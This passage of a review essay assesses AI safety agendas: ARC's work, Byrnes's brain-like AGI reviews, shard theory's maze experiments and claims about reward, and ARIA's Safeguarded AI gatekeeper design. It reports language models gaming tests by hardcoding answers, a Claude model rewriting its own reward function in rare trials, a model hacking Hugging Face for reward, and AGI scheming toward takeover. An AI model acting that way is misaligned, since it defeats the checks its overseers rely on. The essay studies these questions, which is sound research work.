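| Anomaly detection (optional) | No precise conjecture, on the back burner |

ARC can easily share the work on estimators. Winer suggested asking one academic to extend the results to transformers and another to think about Turing machines.

Winer would consider continued failure on the tools for finding structure a "huge red flag", but he set no deadline. Matolcsi had set a clearer test, which was to find one method that could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks. He would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by such a method, and would then have some hope for realistic models. If ARC explained networks doing only one task, he would want to study the details before changing his mind much. ARC has reported results for three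 *AlgZoo* networks, which all do the same task, so it hasn't passed his test.

Winer also explained why ARC wants to build its explanations during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its outputs do. If a network's weights could hide its workings like this, nobody could explain the network after training. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might keep retraining a base model it had built years earlier. ARC would then have missed the start of training and might have to ask the company to begin again. He thought his colleagues accepted that this could be fatal to the plan.

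Winer argued for treating real-world input data differently from the model. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help, so ARC has to learn this from samples. He considered this safe because, unless someone has poisoned the data, nothing has shaped the world to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model's parameters to do so.

Samples of the data can also give more accurate estimates when combined with an analysis of the model. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, and the network outputs the square of its input. If the true average is 1, estimating the average output by averaging the outputs on $T$ samples gives an expected squared error of $6/T$. Using the samples only to estimate the average input, then calculating the average output from it, gives about $4/T$. Winer said that in a few months, ARC had gone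 from not knowing how to approach the problem of real data to having a series of definite technical questions about it.

Winer considered the definition of good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda. He favoured an AI that keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The AI must also have nothing to gain from manipulating that future self into approving of its actions, an incentive that Kosoy's proposal also tries to avoid. Winer expected it to be years before ARC could test any technique for this.

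In 2022, ARC said it was focusing almost entirely on anomaly detection as its approach to ELK. Four years later, anomaly detection is the only ingredient of ARC's plan that Winer calls optional. He still thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, and help to define good behaviour by distinguishing a world that is good from one that only looks good because somebody has hacked the cameras. Without it, ARC would need another way to make that distinction.

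## Steven Byrnes's yearly reviews of brain-like AGI safety

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the Astera Institute, is preparing for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, whereas ARC wants to explain the kinds of network that companies already train. In his latest yearly review, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), he writes that he is working on the same danger as in 2019, when he blogged about it as a hobby. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one powerful learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm differs from the ones behind large language models (LLMs). He expects someone to reverse-engineer or reinvent it eventually, and he thinks the resulting AGI would by default scheme to take over the world.

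Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes and supplies innate rewards. For example, it makes eating pleasant when a person is hungry and injuries painful. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* called this account a "remarkable synthesis" of the research.

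The Steering Subsystem's job resembles that of the reward function in reinforcement learning (RL), the code that scores an AI's behavior. Byrnes imagines programmers who have built a brain-like AGI and don't know what to write in that part of the code. They can switch the AGI off and try again whenever it misbehaves, but only until it is strong enough to resist. Byrnes wants a good answer to be published by the time they look for one. Some of these programmers may be his colleagues at Astera, which is also trying to build brain-like AGI. He says his colleagues don't all share his view of the risk.

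Byrnes asks which innate rewards make some people kind and whether an AGI could have something similar. He would leave out human instincts that an AGI doesn't need, such as those behind teenage angst. He thinks adult motives depend on both innate rewards and upbringing. In *Two paths forward* (Byrnes, 2022), he rejected the idea that raising an AGI in a loving family would be enough to make it kind.

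### Four reviews in five years

Byrnes has reviewed every year since 2022 except 2023. In his 2024 review, he wrote only "I guess I skipped it last year" about the gap, but he covered his progress in late 2023.

| Year | Plan | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No earlier review | Wrote a 15-post introduction, then read about the hypothalamus |
| 2023 | Keep dividing his time as before, with nearly half on social instincts | Late in the year, guessed how one social drive might work |
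| 2024 | None published in a review | Sketched how several social instincts might work |
| 2025 | Return to the big picture of AGI safety, and probably write a neuroscience paper for a journal | Worked on alignment, with slow progress |
| 2026 | Solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, or prove that it has no solution | By July, had a tentative favourite among several designs |

Byrnes also counted "progress towards" either outcome as meeting his plan for 2026, so almost any useful research would qualify, even though the plan sounds easy to fail. The social instincts problem is a better test of his grading because he described the question years before he offered an answer.

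### The open question of 2022

Suppose a friend tells Ana that Leo admires her, and she feels a glow of pleasure. On Byrnes's account, her Steering Subsystem produces the glow, though it can't understand sentences. Her cortex can, but it has learned everything from scratch and stores its knowledge as unlabeled patterns, so nothing marks one of them as "Leo admires me". The Steering Subsystem must still somehow respond to the right pattern.

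Byrnes set out this puzzle in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), which gave only examples of the kind of algorithm to look for. At the end of that year, he still didn't know how social instincts work. He planned to think up theories, compare them with research on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and look for experiments if more than one theory survived. So far he had mostly been reading. He suspected that the experiments would be impossible if human instincts turned out to differ much from those of rats, but thought that several plausible theories would still be much better than none.

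He later said that an answer should ideally be readable pseudocode (an outline of a program) that fits everyday behaviour, makes evolutionary sense, and comes with an account of how neurons carry it out. This is a demanding criterion, and outsiders can apply at least part of it by checking a proposed rule against everyday life.

### The sketch of 2024

In late 2023, Byrnes guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He then got stuck because he didn't understand social status, so he spent part of early 2024 working that out. Many of his other leads were mostly dead ends, but one grew into an eight-part series on how people perceive their own minds.

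He ended the year with *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024). Suppose Leo opens a present from Ana, then looks up and smiles at her. According to the sketch, this happens in Ana's brain:

1. Simple detectors in her brainstem respond to Leo's face. They switch on a signal in her Steering Subsystem that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person."
2. Other parts of her brain have learned which of her thoughts go with this signal, so it also comes on when she merely imagines Leo.
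3. For a fraction of a second, the signal makes her brain ignore what her own body feels. Her cortex is modelling Leo's delight, so the Steering Subsystem can treat any feeling the cortex reports at that moment as his.
4. The Steering Subsystem rewards Ana for Leo's pleasure if she regards him as a friend. If she regards him as an enemy, it does the opposite.

The second step works only if the brain learns from the right moments. Someone who spots a spider while daydreaming about lunch should learn to fear spiders rather than lunch. Byrnes thinks the brainstem ensures this by forcing attention onto the spider before learning happens.

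Byrnes was surprised to find that the same circuit would also explain the drive to feel liked. When Leo smiles at Ana, he is usually thinking about her, so she gets rewarded for his pleasure at the thought of her. Byrnes believes this drive underlies much of people's status-seeking and respect for social norms.

In his 2024 review, Byrnes called it "a banner year". He said that many details remained hazy but that the sketch felt like great progress on the big picture. That grade seems fair, since he had gone from having no theory to having one and didn't claim to have fully met his own criterion.

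### How sure he is, and what could prove him wrong

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the sketch goes on. He calls the detectors, the learned predictions and the division of the brain into two subsystems "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and empathy, which were newer. The particular instincts, including compassion, are "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best". He gives no probabilities, but critics can use this ranking to decide where to look. Unfortunately, he is least sure of the parts that an AGI developer would most want to use.

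He also suggests an experiment in which neuroscientists find one of the brainstem's detectors, such as the one for faces, trace where its signals go, and study each destination as a candidate for the "thinking of another person" signal. Finding that the detectors for faces, voices and touch have no destination in common would count against the sketch. Byrnes names a likely part of the hypothalamus and several alternatives, so failing to find the signal in one place wouldn't count against it. Nobody has yet measured most of the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but he hopes that projects to map the brain's wiring will start to do so within a few years.

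The brief lapse of attention to one's own body is harder to test. Byrnes warns that people rarely notice lapses this short, so Ana can't refute him by saying she didn't feel one. He may be right, but this rules out the easiest check, and testing the claim would require brain recordings.

The claim that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch is easier to dispute. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists disagree and think the genome builds in some of this knowledge. If they are right, the brain may have a ready-labelled concept of other people's feelings, which would remove much of the puzzle he is trying to solve.

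Journal referees could have assessed these points independently. He had expected to submit a paper in spring 2025, but his review of that year doesn't list one. By May 2026, the sketch was a 26-page preprint in its third version.

One reader of the 2024 review doubted that Byrnes would ever find an explicit version of human values that programmers could write into an AI. The reader still thought the research could be very useful and hoped it would connect with the mathematical theory of agents.

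### Into the mud, 2025

Byrnes put the neuroscience on hold and turned to what an AGI's reward function should contain. In his 2025 review, he wrote that his 2024 research had felt like "zipping down a street", while the new work felt like wading through waist-deep mud. He explained that neuroscience questions come with plenty of experimental evidence and are certain to have answers, while nobody knows whether the alignment problem for brain-like AGI has a solution.

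He had been considering two types of plan since at least 2022, and he now thought both had "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all":

- **Give the AGI particular desires directly**, such as a desire to follow the law. Byrnes worried that these desires wouldn't keep their meaning as the AGI learned new things and thought of options its designers had never considered.
- **Give it a reward function based on human social instincts.** Byrnes worried that these instincts lead to good behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed, lives among people and has no overwhelming power over them.

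To keep his spirits up, Byrnes kept a list of things he had learned since 2024, and it got "pretty long". This is weak evidence of progress, because such a list can grow every year without showing how much is left to learn. His verdict on the two plans, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks," is more informative, because few researchers would write that about their own main ideas.

### Sympathy and approval, 2026

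The one question Byrnes had left for 2026 was what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do. He spent about four months on it and published his notes in July.

By then he had named the two rewards in the sketch. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes them feel good when a friend thinks well of them. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would try to give people as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In people, Approval Reward works against this by making them proud of being honest and of respecting what others want.

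Byrnes noticed that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligence that could never get caught might have no such restraint. He argued both the optimistic and pessimistic sides and concluded that pride in being honest can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

Byrnes explains the right way using the example of Bob, who becomes proud of his knowledge of wine. If Bob learned about wine to impress his friends, seeming to be an expert might serve him just as well as being one. If he loved wine first, he would come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes would therefore build an AGI that hates being confused, hoping it would become proud of finding out the truth and telling people.

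Byrnes calls this a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", and admits that it resembles him. It would advise people on how to protect the world from a misaligned superintelligence. This was his favourite plan, although he wrote, "I hate it and expect it to fail". One reason is that people might not believe the AGI's advice.

Byrnes next wanted to study why personalities differ, such as why some people seek the truth while others say whatever pleases their listeners. If differences in innate drives explain this, they might show which settings to choose for an AGI. At the end of 2024, he had said he would probably return to studying human instincts once he knew what he needed from them, and he roughly followed that plan.

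### Put aside or mistaken

Byrnes usually makes clear whether he has run out of time, lost interest or changed his mind. In 2025, he gave up "for now" on studying scenarios in which many AGIs compete. He had a pile of notes and "much lingering confusion", and he had come to expect that a single superintelligence would dominate, which would make the question irrelevant. He also published a list of neuroscience questions he had dropped, in case readers wanted to take them up.

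Byrnes also hasn't settled how an AGI's desires should change as it learns. He wrote two posts on this in 2025, and by December he wasn't sure he still agreed with everything in the second. If programmers keep correcting the AGI's reactions, it may learn to satisfy the corrections rather than their purpose. If they stop, the old reactions may lose their meaning as the AGI's understanding of the world changes. In July 2026, Byrnes wrote that he had kept rejecting each option in favour of the other. He now leaned towards continuing the corrections, because people face the same dilemma and mostly do this.

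Byrnes has also admitted several errors. In 2024, he replaced a flawed post about liking and admiring, and a year later the replacement needed "an important correction". His colleague Seth Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft of the 2025 posts on sympathy and approval, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote them.

In July 2026, Byrnes corrected an assumption that he said had been mostly in his own head. He had linked pausing the updates to an AGI's reactions with making it less ruthless, but he now thinks it leads to something more like a phobia. For example, someone who avoids all dogs after one bite never has the experiences that would correct the fear, but avoiding dogs doesn't make them kinder.

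None of these corrections affects the premise that the dangerous AI will work like a brain.

### The language models that kept improving

Byrnes gives what he calls a diplomatic and an undiplomatic answer to this objection. The diplomatic answer is that nobody knows which algorithm will lead to AGI, so researchers should prepare for several, and very few are preparing for brain-like AGI. The undiplomatic answer is that he expects LLMs to level off before they become AGI. In both 2024 and 2025, he added "But any day now, right?" after conceding that they hadn't leveled off yet.

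Neither review gives a date for this, or an achievement that would show he was wrong. Meanwhile, LLMs have kept improving. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without instructions.

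These results don't refute him, because by AGI he means a much more capable AI, something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. Byrnes also published several posts about LLMs in 2026. According to the title of one from July, they are "(still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL". In another, from March, he argued that an AI can't learn by imitation how to keep learning.

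*My research agenda and work*, a rival programme's statement, argues against Byrnes that developers will most likely reach dangerous AI by adding continuous learning and better self-management to LLMs, though it allows that his scenario could overtake this one. If the LLM route does come first, much of his work on reward functions may come too late or apply to the wrong kind of AI.

The diplomatic answer justifies some work on brain-like AGI even for people who think LLMs will probably reach AGI first, but it justifies less work as LLMs get closer. The undiplomatic answer would be proved wrong only if an LLM became able to run the world by itself, and by then Byrnes would have no time to change agendas.

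## Shard theory's early claims and what its authors later said of them

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started from a similar view to Byrnes's, that people learn most of their values during their lives, guided by innate rewards. Byrnes asks what those rewards are, while Pope and Turner asked what a reward does to the mind that receives it, since AI developers train with rewards too. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time these thoughts grow into a "friendship" shard.

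### What reward does to a learner

Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, set out the central argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a girl finds a jar of sweets and eats one. The taste triggers a reward, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "there's the jar" and "climb on the chair". She wasn't thinking about reward, so her brain had no thought of reward to strengthen. She may later learn that some drug would give her far more reward than any sweet, and still not want it.

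Pope and Turner made three main claims:

- **Reward shapes a learner but doesn't automatically become its goal.** If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot gets better at finding trash and binning it. When it later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it. Turner expected trained agents to care about reward only weakly, if at all.
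- **Values are shards, meaning influences on decisions that particular situations activate.** Mia's sweets shard is strong in her grandmother's kitchen and hardly matters at school. Some shards can plan. If Mia comes to care about her health, she may avoid the sweets aisle so that she won't be tempted.
- **Human values form in this way, so an AI's values might too.** Developers could then shape those values by choosing what to reward, and when.

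Turner defended the first claim mainly by attacking arguments for the opposite view. Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising reward, but they assume unrealistic conditions, such as the agent trying every action. In the real world, an agent that tried every action once would soon kill itself. Others argued that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so the agents must want it. Turner replied that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people don't make that their goal. He also argued that if the only red object in training is the target, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red things.

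These replies show that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. To argue that it is unlikely, Turner relied on the point that Mia wasn't thinking about reward. Training could strengthen thoughts about reward only once an AI had them, and he expected it to have other values by then.

### What the theory predicts

If Mia takes a sweet, a shard theorist can say that her sweets shard was active, and if she refuses, that her health shard was stronger, but neither explanation would have helped anyone predict her choice. The theory makes a prediction only when it ties a shard to past rewards. In that case, Mia should want sweets most in places like those where she used to get them.

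Lawrence Chan, one of the three reviewers of Wentworth's hypothesis, divided shard theory into nine claims in December 2022 and had reservations about all of them. He knew of no precise definition of a shard and wasn't sure how he would identify one in a neural network or even in himself. The theory also didn't specify how competing shards combine to produce an action. Until somebody filled these gaps, "agents are made of shards" was mostly a new description of familiar behaviour. Another critic later complained that almost none of the theory's true claims were original.

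Chan's other objections were to falsifiable claims. He doubted that developers could reliably shape an AI's values through rewards, since even small networks trained on the same data can develop different internal methods.

He also expected sophisticated AIs to behave as if they wanted reward. An AI trained on one task can succeed by pursuing any of several things that correlate with reward, such as binned trash or red objects. As developers add tasks, fewer of these substitutes work on all of them, so training increasingly favours an AI that pursues reward itself. Turner's point about evolution doesn't rebut this argument, because it rests on the breadth of training and not on selection alone.

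One commenter answered that programmers would notice an AI seeking reward and change the training. Chan replied that the programmers would need a second measure to notice this, and would then be selecting for AIs that did well on both measures.

The claim about people drew objections from biology. Geoffrey Miller argued that many human values are partly heritable, which he thought contradicted the theory. A defender of shard theory replied that he had misread its assumption that brain circuits start out random, which was meant only locally. Heritability alone doesn't refute the theory, because genes could also affect what a child finds rewarding. Instincts are harder for it to explain: a new mother cares for her first baby without having practised, and rats deprived of salt are drawn to signs of very salty water. One respondent conceded that the theory, in its pure form, "loses points" on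 both examples.

### A mouse in a maze

Chan suggested looking for shards in small trained agents, and Turner's team soon published such a study. They used a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

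Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023) invited readers to predict the results of their experiments. The team had already finished the first phase, and each member had privately recorded predictions along the way to guard against hindsight bias. They promised to publish their own answers in a retrospective, which doesn't seem to have appeared, so the public record consists of readers' forecasts and a few of Turner's.

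*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* asked readers to divide their confidence between a single goal, several goals that depend on context, and "something else weirder". Four readers posted full or nearly full answers in the comments. Three gave the shard-like option (several goals) 60, 20 and 15 percent, and the fourth put 99 percent on something weirder.

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) posted their results in March, and the paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) followed in October. The team found that the network has several goals that depend on context and stores them redundantly in many places. But this was a fairly easy test to pass, since they had picked this network because it was already known to pursue the wrong goal some of the time. Some of the questions also asked what the team "will conclude", and one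 reader filled in the blank with "conclude what you want%". The team wrote these questions, ran the tests and decided the answers.

The clearest advance test of shard theory concerned how the mouse responds to its distance from the cheese. On the usual view of reinforcement learning, the number of steps to the cheese should affect the mouse's behavior. Before the project, Turner used shard theory to predict that the straight-line distance would matter too, so cheese just behind a wall would attract the mouse even if the route to it was long.

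The team looked at mazes with a fork where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the top right. They fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. It predicted correctly whether the mouse would get the cheese 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for always guessing that it would. Four distances seemed to matter, and the team later checked them with a more careful analysis:

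| Distance | Effect of a greater distance on reaching the cheese | Coefficient | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to cheese, straight line | Less likely, as Turner predicted | −0.623 | Weak evidence |
| Fork to cheese, along the path | Less likely, as the team expected | −1.084 | Strong evidence |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | Less likely | −2.786 | Strong evidence |
| Fork to top-right block, straight line | More likely, the opposite of what the team expected | +1.326 | Statistical artefact |

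Turner's prediction came out right, but on the weakest evidence of the three effects that survived. It also doesn't favour shard theory very much. One reader predicted that straight-line distance would matter and path distance wouldn't, and he seems to have got there by thinking about how this type of network processes images. (He had talked to the team about their results, so his forecast wasn't entirely blind.)

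The cheese's distance from the top right had a strong effect, which fits the theory better. Cheese close to that region attracted the mouse more, and the mouse had earned all its rewards there.

The team acknowledged that they had wrongly expected the mouse to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner, and that for a while they had dismissed mazes where it stopped elsewhere as exceptions. They later decided that its goals were more complex.

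### Removing the cheese from the mouse's mind

The team also tried to change the mouse's goals without retraining it. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, recorded 32,768 of its internal values each time, and took the difference. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Three readers had estimated a 50 to 70 percent chance that some edit could cut cheese-finding by 90 percent without greatly disrupting the mouse's trips to the corner.

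The team first thought they had removed a general desire for cheese, but the vector seems to have hidden the cheese from the mouse instead. If they had removed a general desire, adding the vector should have made the mouse keener, but it did almost nothing. The vector also worked in a different maze only if the cheese was in roughly the same place.

They then found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location. By raising a single value in one of them, they could often send the mouse to a spot they chose, though this worked less well away from the upper right. They called such circuits "cheese subshards". That may be right, but tracking the cheese's location is compatible with almost any theory of what the mouse wants. They wrote that they didn't yet understand how the rest of the network used these channels.

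*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a follow-up study of the same network, still describes the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question. A commenter on the original results predicted that as agents improved, "it wants the cheese" would describe them better than "a collection of shards", and that this would happen at or even below human-level ability. Results from such a simple mouse agent can't show whether that prediction is right.

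### Turner's most successful prediction

The cheese vector led Turner to a broader conjecture, that researchers could change important properties of a model by adding and subtracting vectors like this one. For example, they might find a "niceness vector" in a language model. He recorded his confidence that the method could quickly change a language model's values:

| When | Confidence |
|---|---|
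| Early in the project | 60% |
| 4 March 2023 | 35% |
| 9 March 2023 | 65% |

In a note added in 2024, Turner wrote that the conjecture "seems true" and called it "my most successful prediction ever". By then, researchers had steered GPT-2 and Llama 2 in this way, and the technique had grown into a small research field. He deserves credit for seeing the possibility so early, from experiments on a simulated mouse. He also wrote that he had stood by the idea while colleagues were incredulous, but the old figures, which he left in place, show that for a few days he thought it more likely to fail than to work.

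One correct forecast, made with around 60 percent confidence, is little evidence of his calibration. The note also doesn't include scores for the two forecasts he had recorded alongside it, about game-playing agents and about matching a more elaborate editing method. And the correct forecast was about steering, which could work just as well if networks contained no shards.

### Why the theory stopped growing

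Turner later explained that he had written so little more about shard theory because he "got stuck and burned out" before he "could get past the 101-level content". Some people had told him that everyone already knew it, and he felt he was failing to get his intuitions across. He had also come to think theory mattered less than checking whether real systems have several context-dependent values at all, and he thought the maze study had since confirmed that they do.

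A critic said that shard theorists had neglected their most interesting question, how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. Turner replied that he had written about it once, in some detail.

In the LessWrong forum's review of its 2022 posts, Turner called the reward essay his most important of that year and wished he had written it more plainly. He also said he was "less wedded" to working out which shards will form and making sure they don't care about bad things. He now expected the most important AIs to be language models with tools, and didn't think the models themselves would be agents. This is a large concession, because shaping an AI's shards was how the theory was supposed to help with alignment, and he made it in passing, in a review of a different post.

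Pope was still speaking for shard theory in June 2023, when Filan's podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as one of the theory's leading researchers. The detailed self-grades are all Turner's, so we can't tell from them how much Pope's views have changed.

### Do language models want reward?

By 2025, companies were training language models heavily with rewards, and the models often cheated. A model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write the expected answers into the code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Turner found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners more than any other model he had used. Many readers took reward hacking as proof that his essay was wrong. One critic called the essay "harmful" and wrote that reward is the optimization target for people and language models, and that this is why Claude cheats.

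Turner responded with a claim-by-claim assessment. He had also added dated notes to the essay itself over the years. Together they give this record:

| Position in 2022 | What Turner did with it |
|---|---|
| Reward isn't a trained agent's goal by definition | Still defends it |
| In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals | Still defends it |
| Training won't produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal | Still expects this, with less confidence |
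| Reward works by strengthening the thoughts that led to it | Broadened in November 2022, since reward can also create new ways of thinking |
| The lessons probably apply to reinforcement learning in general | Narrowed in September 2023 to one family of algorithms |
| A system early in training won't know about reward, so it can't learn to seek it | Withdrawn for language models |

The withdrawn argument is the one that made reward-seeking look unlikely. Mia had never heard of reward when she found the sweets, but a language model is trained on a lot of text about it before anyone starts rewarding the model, so rewards could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner wrote that he hadn't understood language models well enough in 2022, and pointed out that he had admitted in the essay that he hadn't analysed this case. He also worries that models may have learned the idea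 that smart AIs seek reward, and may act on it.

The essay now covers only "model-free policy gradient" algorithms, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly after each reward. Critics complained that this leaves out systems that plan ahead using a model of the world, including people and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

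Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that shapes it. Once training ends, nothing is shaping the model, so reward can be its goal only in the first sense. The two are harder to tell apart in people, who keep learning as they act. In the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target*, Turner agreed that he had been imprecise about the difference between a trained network and an agent.

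His main defence against the evidence of cheating also rests on a distinction, between specification gaming and reward optimization. A model that writes test answers into its code has found an unintended way to do what the tests check, which he calls specification gaming. A reward optimizer would try to change the score itself, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates it. He says the essay was only about reward optimizers, and its text supports him, because it defines one as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

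The distinction is fair, but it is a better defence of the essay's argument than of its advice. Turner had told researchers to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximise. But developers whose models cheat on tests have good reason to worry about what those tests reward, whether or not the score is the models' goal.

Turner's evidence on reward optimizers comes from an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports him on tampering, but he acknowledges that nobody has good data on models that seek reward without tampering, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may only mean that it wants to do well.

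Newer incidents raise the same difficulty. In 2026 Christiano discussed a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face to earn reward. Under Turner's distinction, the model would be gaming the specification if it hacked in to steal the answers to a test, and seeking reward if it did so to change its score.

One reviewer found the distinction less clear. He had ranked the essay among the best posts of 2022, but he withdrew his review and later restored it with a clarification. He still agreed that models don't by definition seek reward, but he thought reward-seeking was very likely in practice and cited Claude's cheating on tests as an example.

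Turner has now made two falsifiable predictions. In the first, he expects no published result to show that ordinary reward training has turned a model into a reward optimizer. To count, the model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied situations, without instructions to maximise reward, and try to influence the reward signal itself. The second prediction would fail only if researchers also showed that the behaviour didn't come from stories about misbehaving AIs in the model's training data.

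These tests are much better than the ones he set for the maze, because other people could apply them. But they are narrower than his own definition. He counts a model as optimizing reward if it searches for whatever odd input gets the highest score from its particular reward model. A model could do this without tampering with anything, so it might not contradict either prediction.

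## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: dated milestones and cancelled stages

Safeguarded AI is the only one of the six programmes run by a government agency, ARIA, which has backed it with £59 million and expects it to end in December 2027. Its plan had to specify what each team would deliver and by when, something independent researchers seldom do. ARIA has since cancelled large parts of the original plan.

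### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, starts from the limits of testing. Testers can ask a model only a finite number of questions, and users will later ask others or build the model into larger systems that nobody has tested. Tests can therefore prove that a model has a problem, but they give only weak evidence that it has none. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition, such as a proof that the chance of serious harm stays below a stated limit.

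In his design, a "gatekeeper" checks for this guarantee before an AI system may act. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to decide when to charge and discharge large batteries. With invented numbers, the process would go like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid that covers demand, weather and equipment failures.
2. They write a specification. On any day, the controller may have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a blackout that wouldn't have happened if it had done nothing.
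3. A powerful AI, which the operator keeps isolated because it might be dangerous, designs a controller and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the operator switches the controller on.
5. While the controller runs, monitors compare sensor readings with the model. If a safety check fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

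The design relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The program that checks the isolated AI's proofs is simple enough for people to verify, so they don't have to trust the AI itself. They still have to trust the model and the specification, so Dalrymple wanted both written in a language that human experts and computers could read.

Some quantities in the model have no known probability. Engineers may know only that a new factory will draw between 0 and 50 megawatts, so the guarantee has to hold for every value in that range. This is close to Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent also plans for the worst case. Dalrymple cited Kosoy's work with Appel, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists her now-closed project on learning-theoretic AI safety.

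Dalrymple relaxed the standard of proof early on. By version 1.1 of the thesis, he also accepted some estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that developers trained against deliberately difficult cases. This guarantee is much weaker because an operator has to stop computing at some point and won't know how far off the estimate still is. He announced the change at the top of the document.

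### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple named three claims that he wanted to refute, each with its own demonstration:

1. Nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety. To refute this, the programme would build a tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians could model systems such as power grids and epidemics, and specify what counts as safe.
2. Even if they could, it wouldn't be economically competitive to train an AI that provably meets the specification. Here the programme would train a controller for an important complex system, at least in simulation, with proved limits on its risk. The controller would have to perform better than uncertified ones and cope better with mishaps.
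3. Even then, nobody would use such an AI, because businesses would choose ordinary AI instead. The programme would get an organisation to keep one in real use.

Dalrymple wanted a "compelling proof-of-concept demonstration" in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. AI would have to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations, in an area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His examples included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

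These success criteria are better than those of most other agendas. Each addresses a view that people hold, and an outsider could check whether an organisation is using the system. Dalrymple thought any one success would make the programme valuable and all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". He said less about what he would conclude from a failure.

Dalrymple also set strategic targets. They concerned a possible agreement between governments and AI companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until such systems could protect the world from rogue AI. He estimated the current perception to be that this would take 30 years of research and provide only 3 percent of unconstrained AI's economic value in the meantime. In his simplified model, nobody would want an agreement on those terms. If the research took less than 15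 years and the value exceeded 5 percent, the agreement could become stable, because each party would do best to keep to it as long as the others did. He hoped a successful programme would shift the perception to 13 years and 6 percent, and estimated that the reality would then be 10 years and 20 percent.

Nobody can find out by the end of 2027 whether the research takes less than 15 years. ARIA could ask decision-makers what they expect, but Dalrymple's stated aim was a "global scientific consensus". He didn't say how many scientists would have to agree.

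### A timetable to the end of 2027

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning work. It had to be a British non-profit with excellent security, because a method for making AI meet any specification would also help people whose specifications are harmful. The timetable for applicants appeared in a June 2025 call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025):

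- **May 2026:** The machine-learning organisation signs off the initial requirements for the software platform and its user interface.
- **July 2026:** ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four areas.
- **September 2026:** The theorists hand over a full specification of the language for models, safety requirements and proofs.
- **August or September 2027:** Developers finish the platform and the interface, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance.
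- **End of 2027:** The application teams deliver deployable products or real pilot deployments.

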